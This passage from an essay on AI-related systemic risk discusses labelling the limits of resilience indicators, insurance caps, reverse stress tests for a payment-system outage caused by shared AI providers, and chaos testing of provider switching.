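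A simpler improvement is to state the largest loss that each indicator covers. A company could report an average recovery time of four hours and add that the figure comes from failures affecting up to 10,000 customers, and that it has not tested larger ones. UNDRR's "excluding COVID-19" is a label of this kind. Insurance contracts also state limits, because the insurer needs to know the most it could owe. Current policies for AI typically have limits in the tens of millions of dollars, and some exclude large failures at the companies that supply the models. Labels like these don't estimate the tail, but they stop readers from assuming that an indicator includes it.

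For events with no history, a government can borrow the reverse stress test from banking and work back from a failure. It might imagine that a national payment system has been down for two weeks, then ask what could have caused the outage and why the backups didn't work. One answer might be that the banks and their backup suppliers all relied on the same AI provider. The government could then measure that dependence directly. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks how many AI agents rely on the same three model providers, the same cloud companies or the same outside tools.

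People may still overlook the right scenario, but they can test some of the answers. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask for chaos testing where appropriate. In chaos testing, engineers deliberately disable part of a system to see whether the rest keeps working. A bank that claims it can switch AI providers within an hour could test that claim by disconnecting its main provider on a quiet Sunday.
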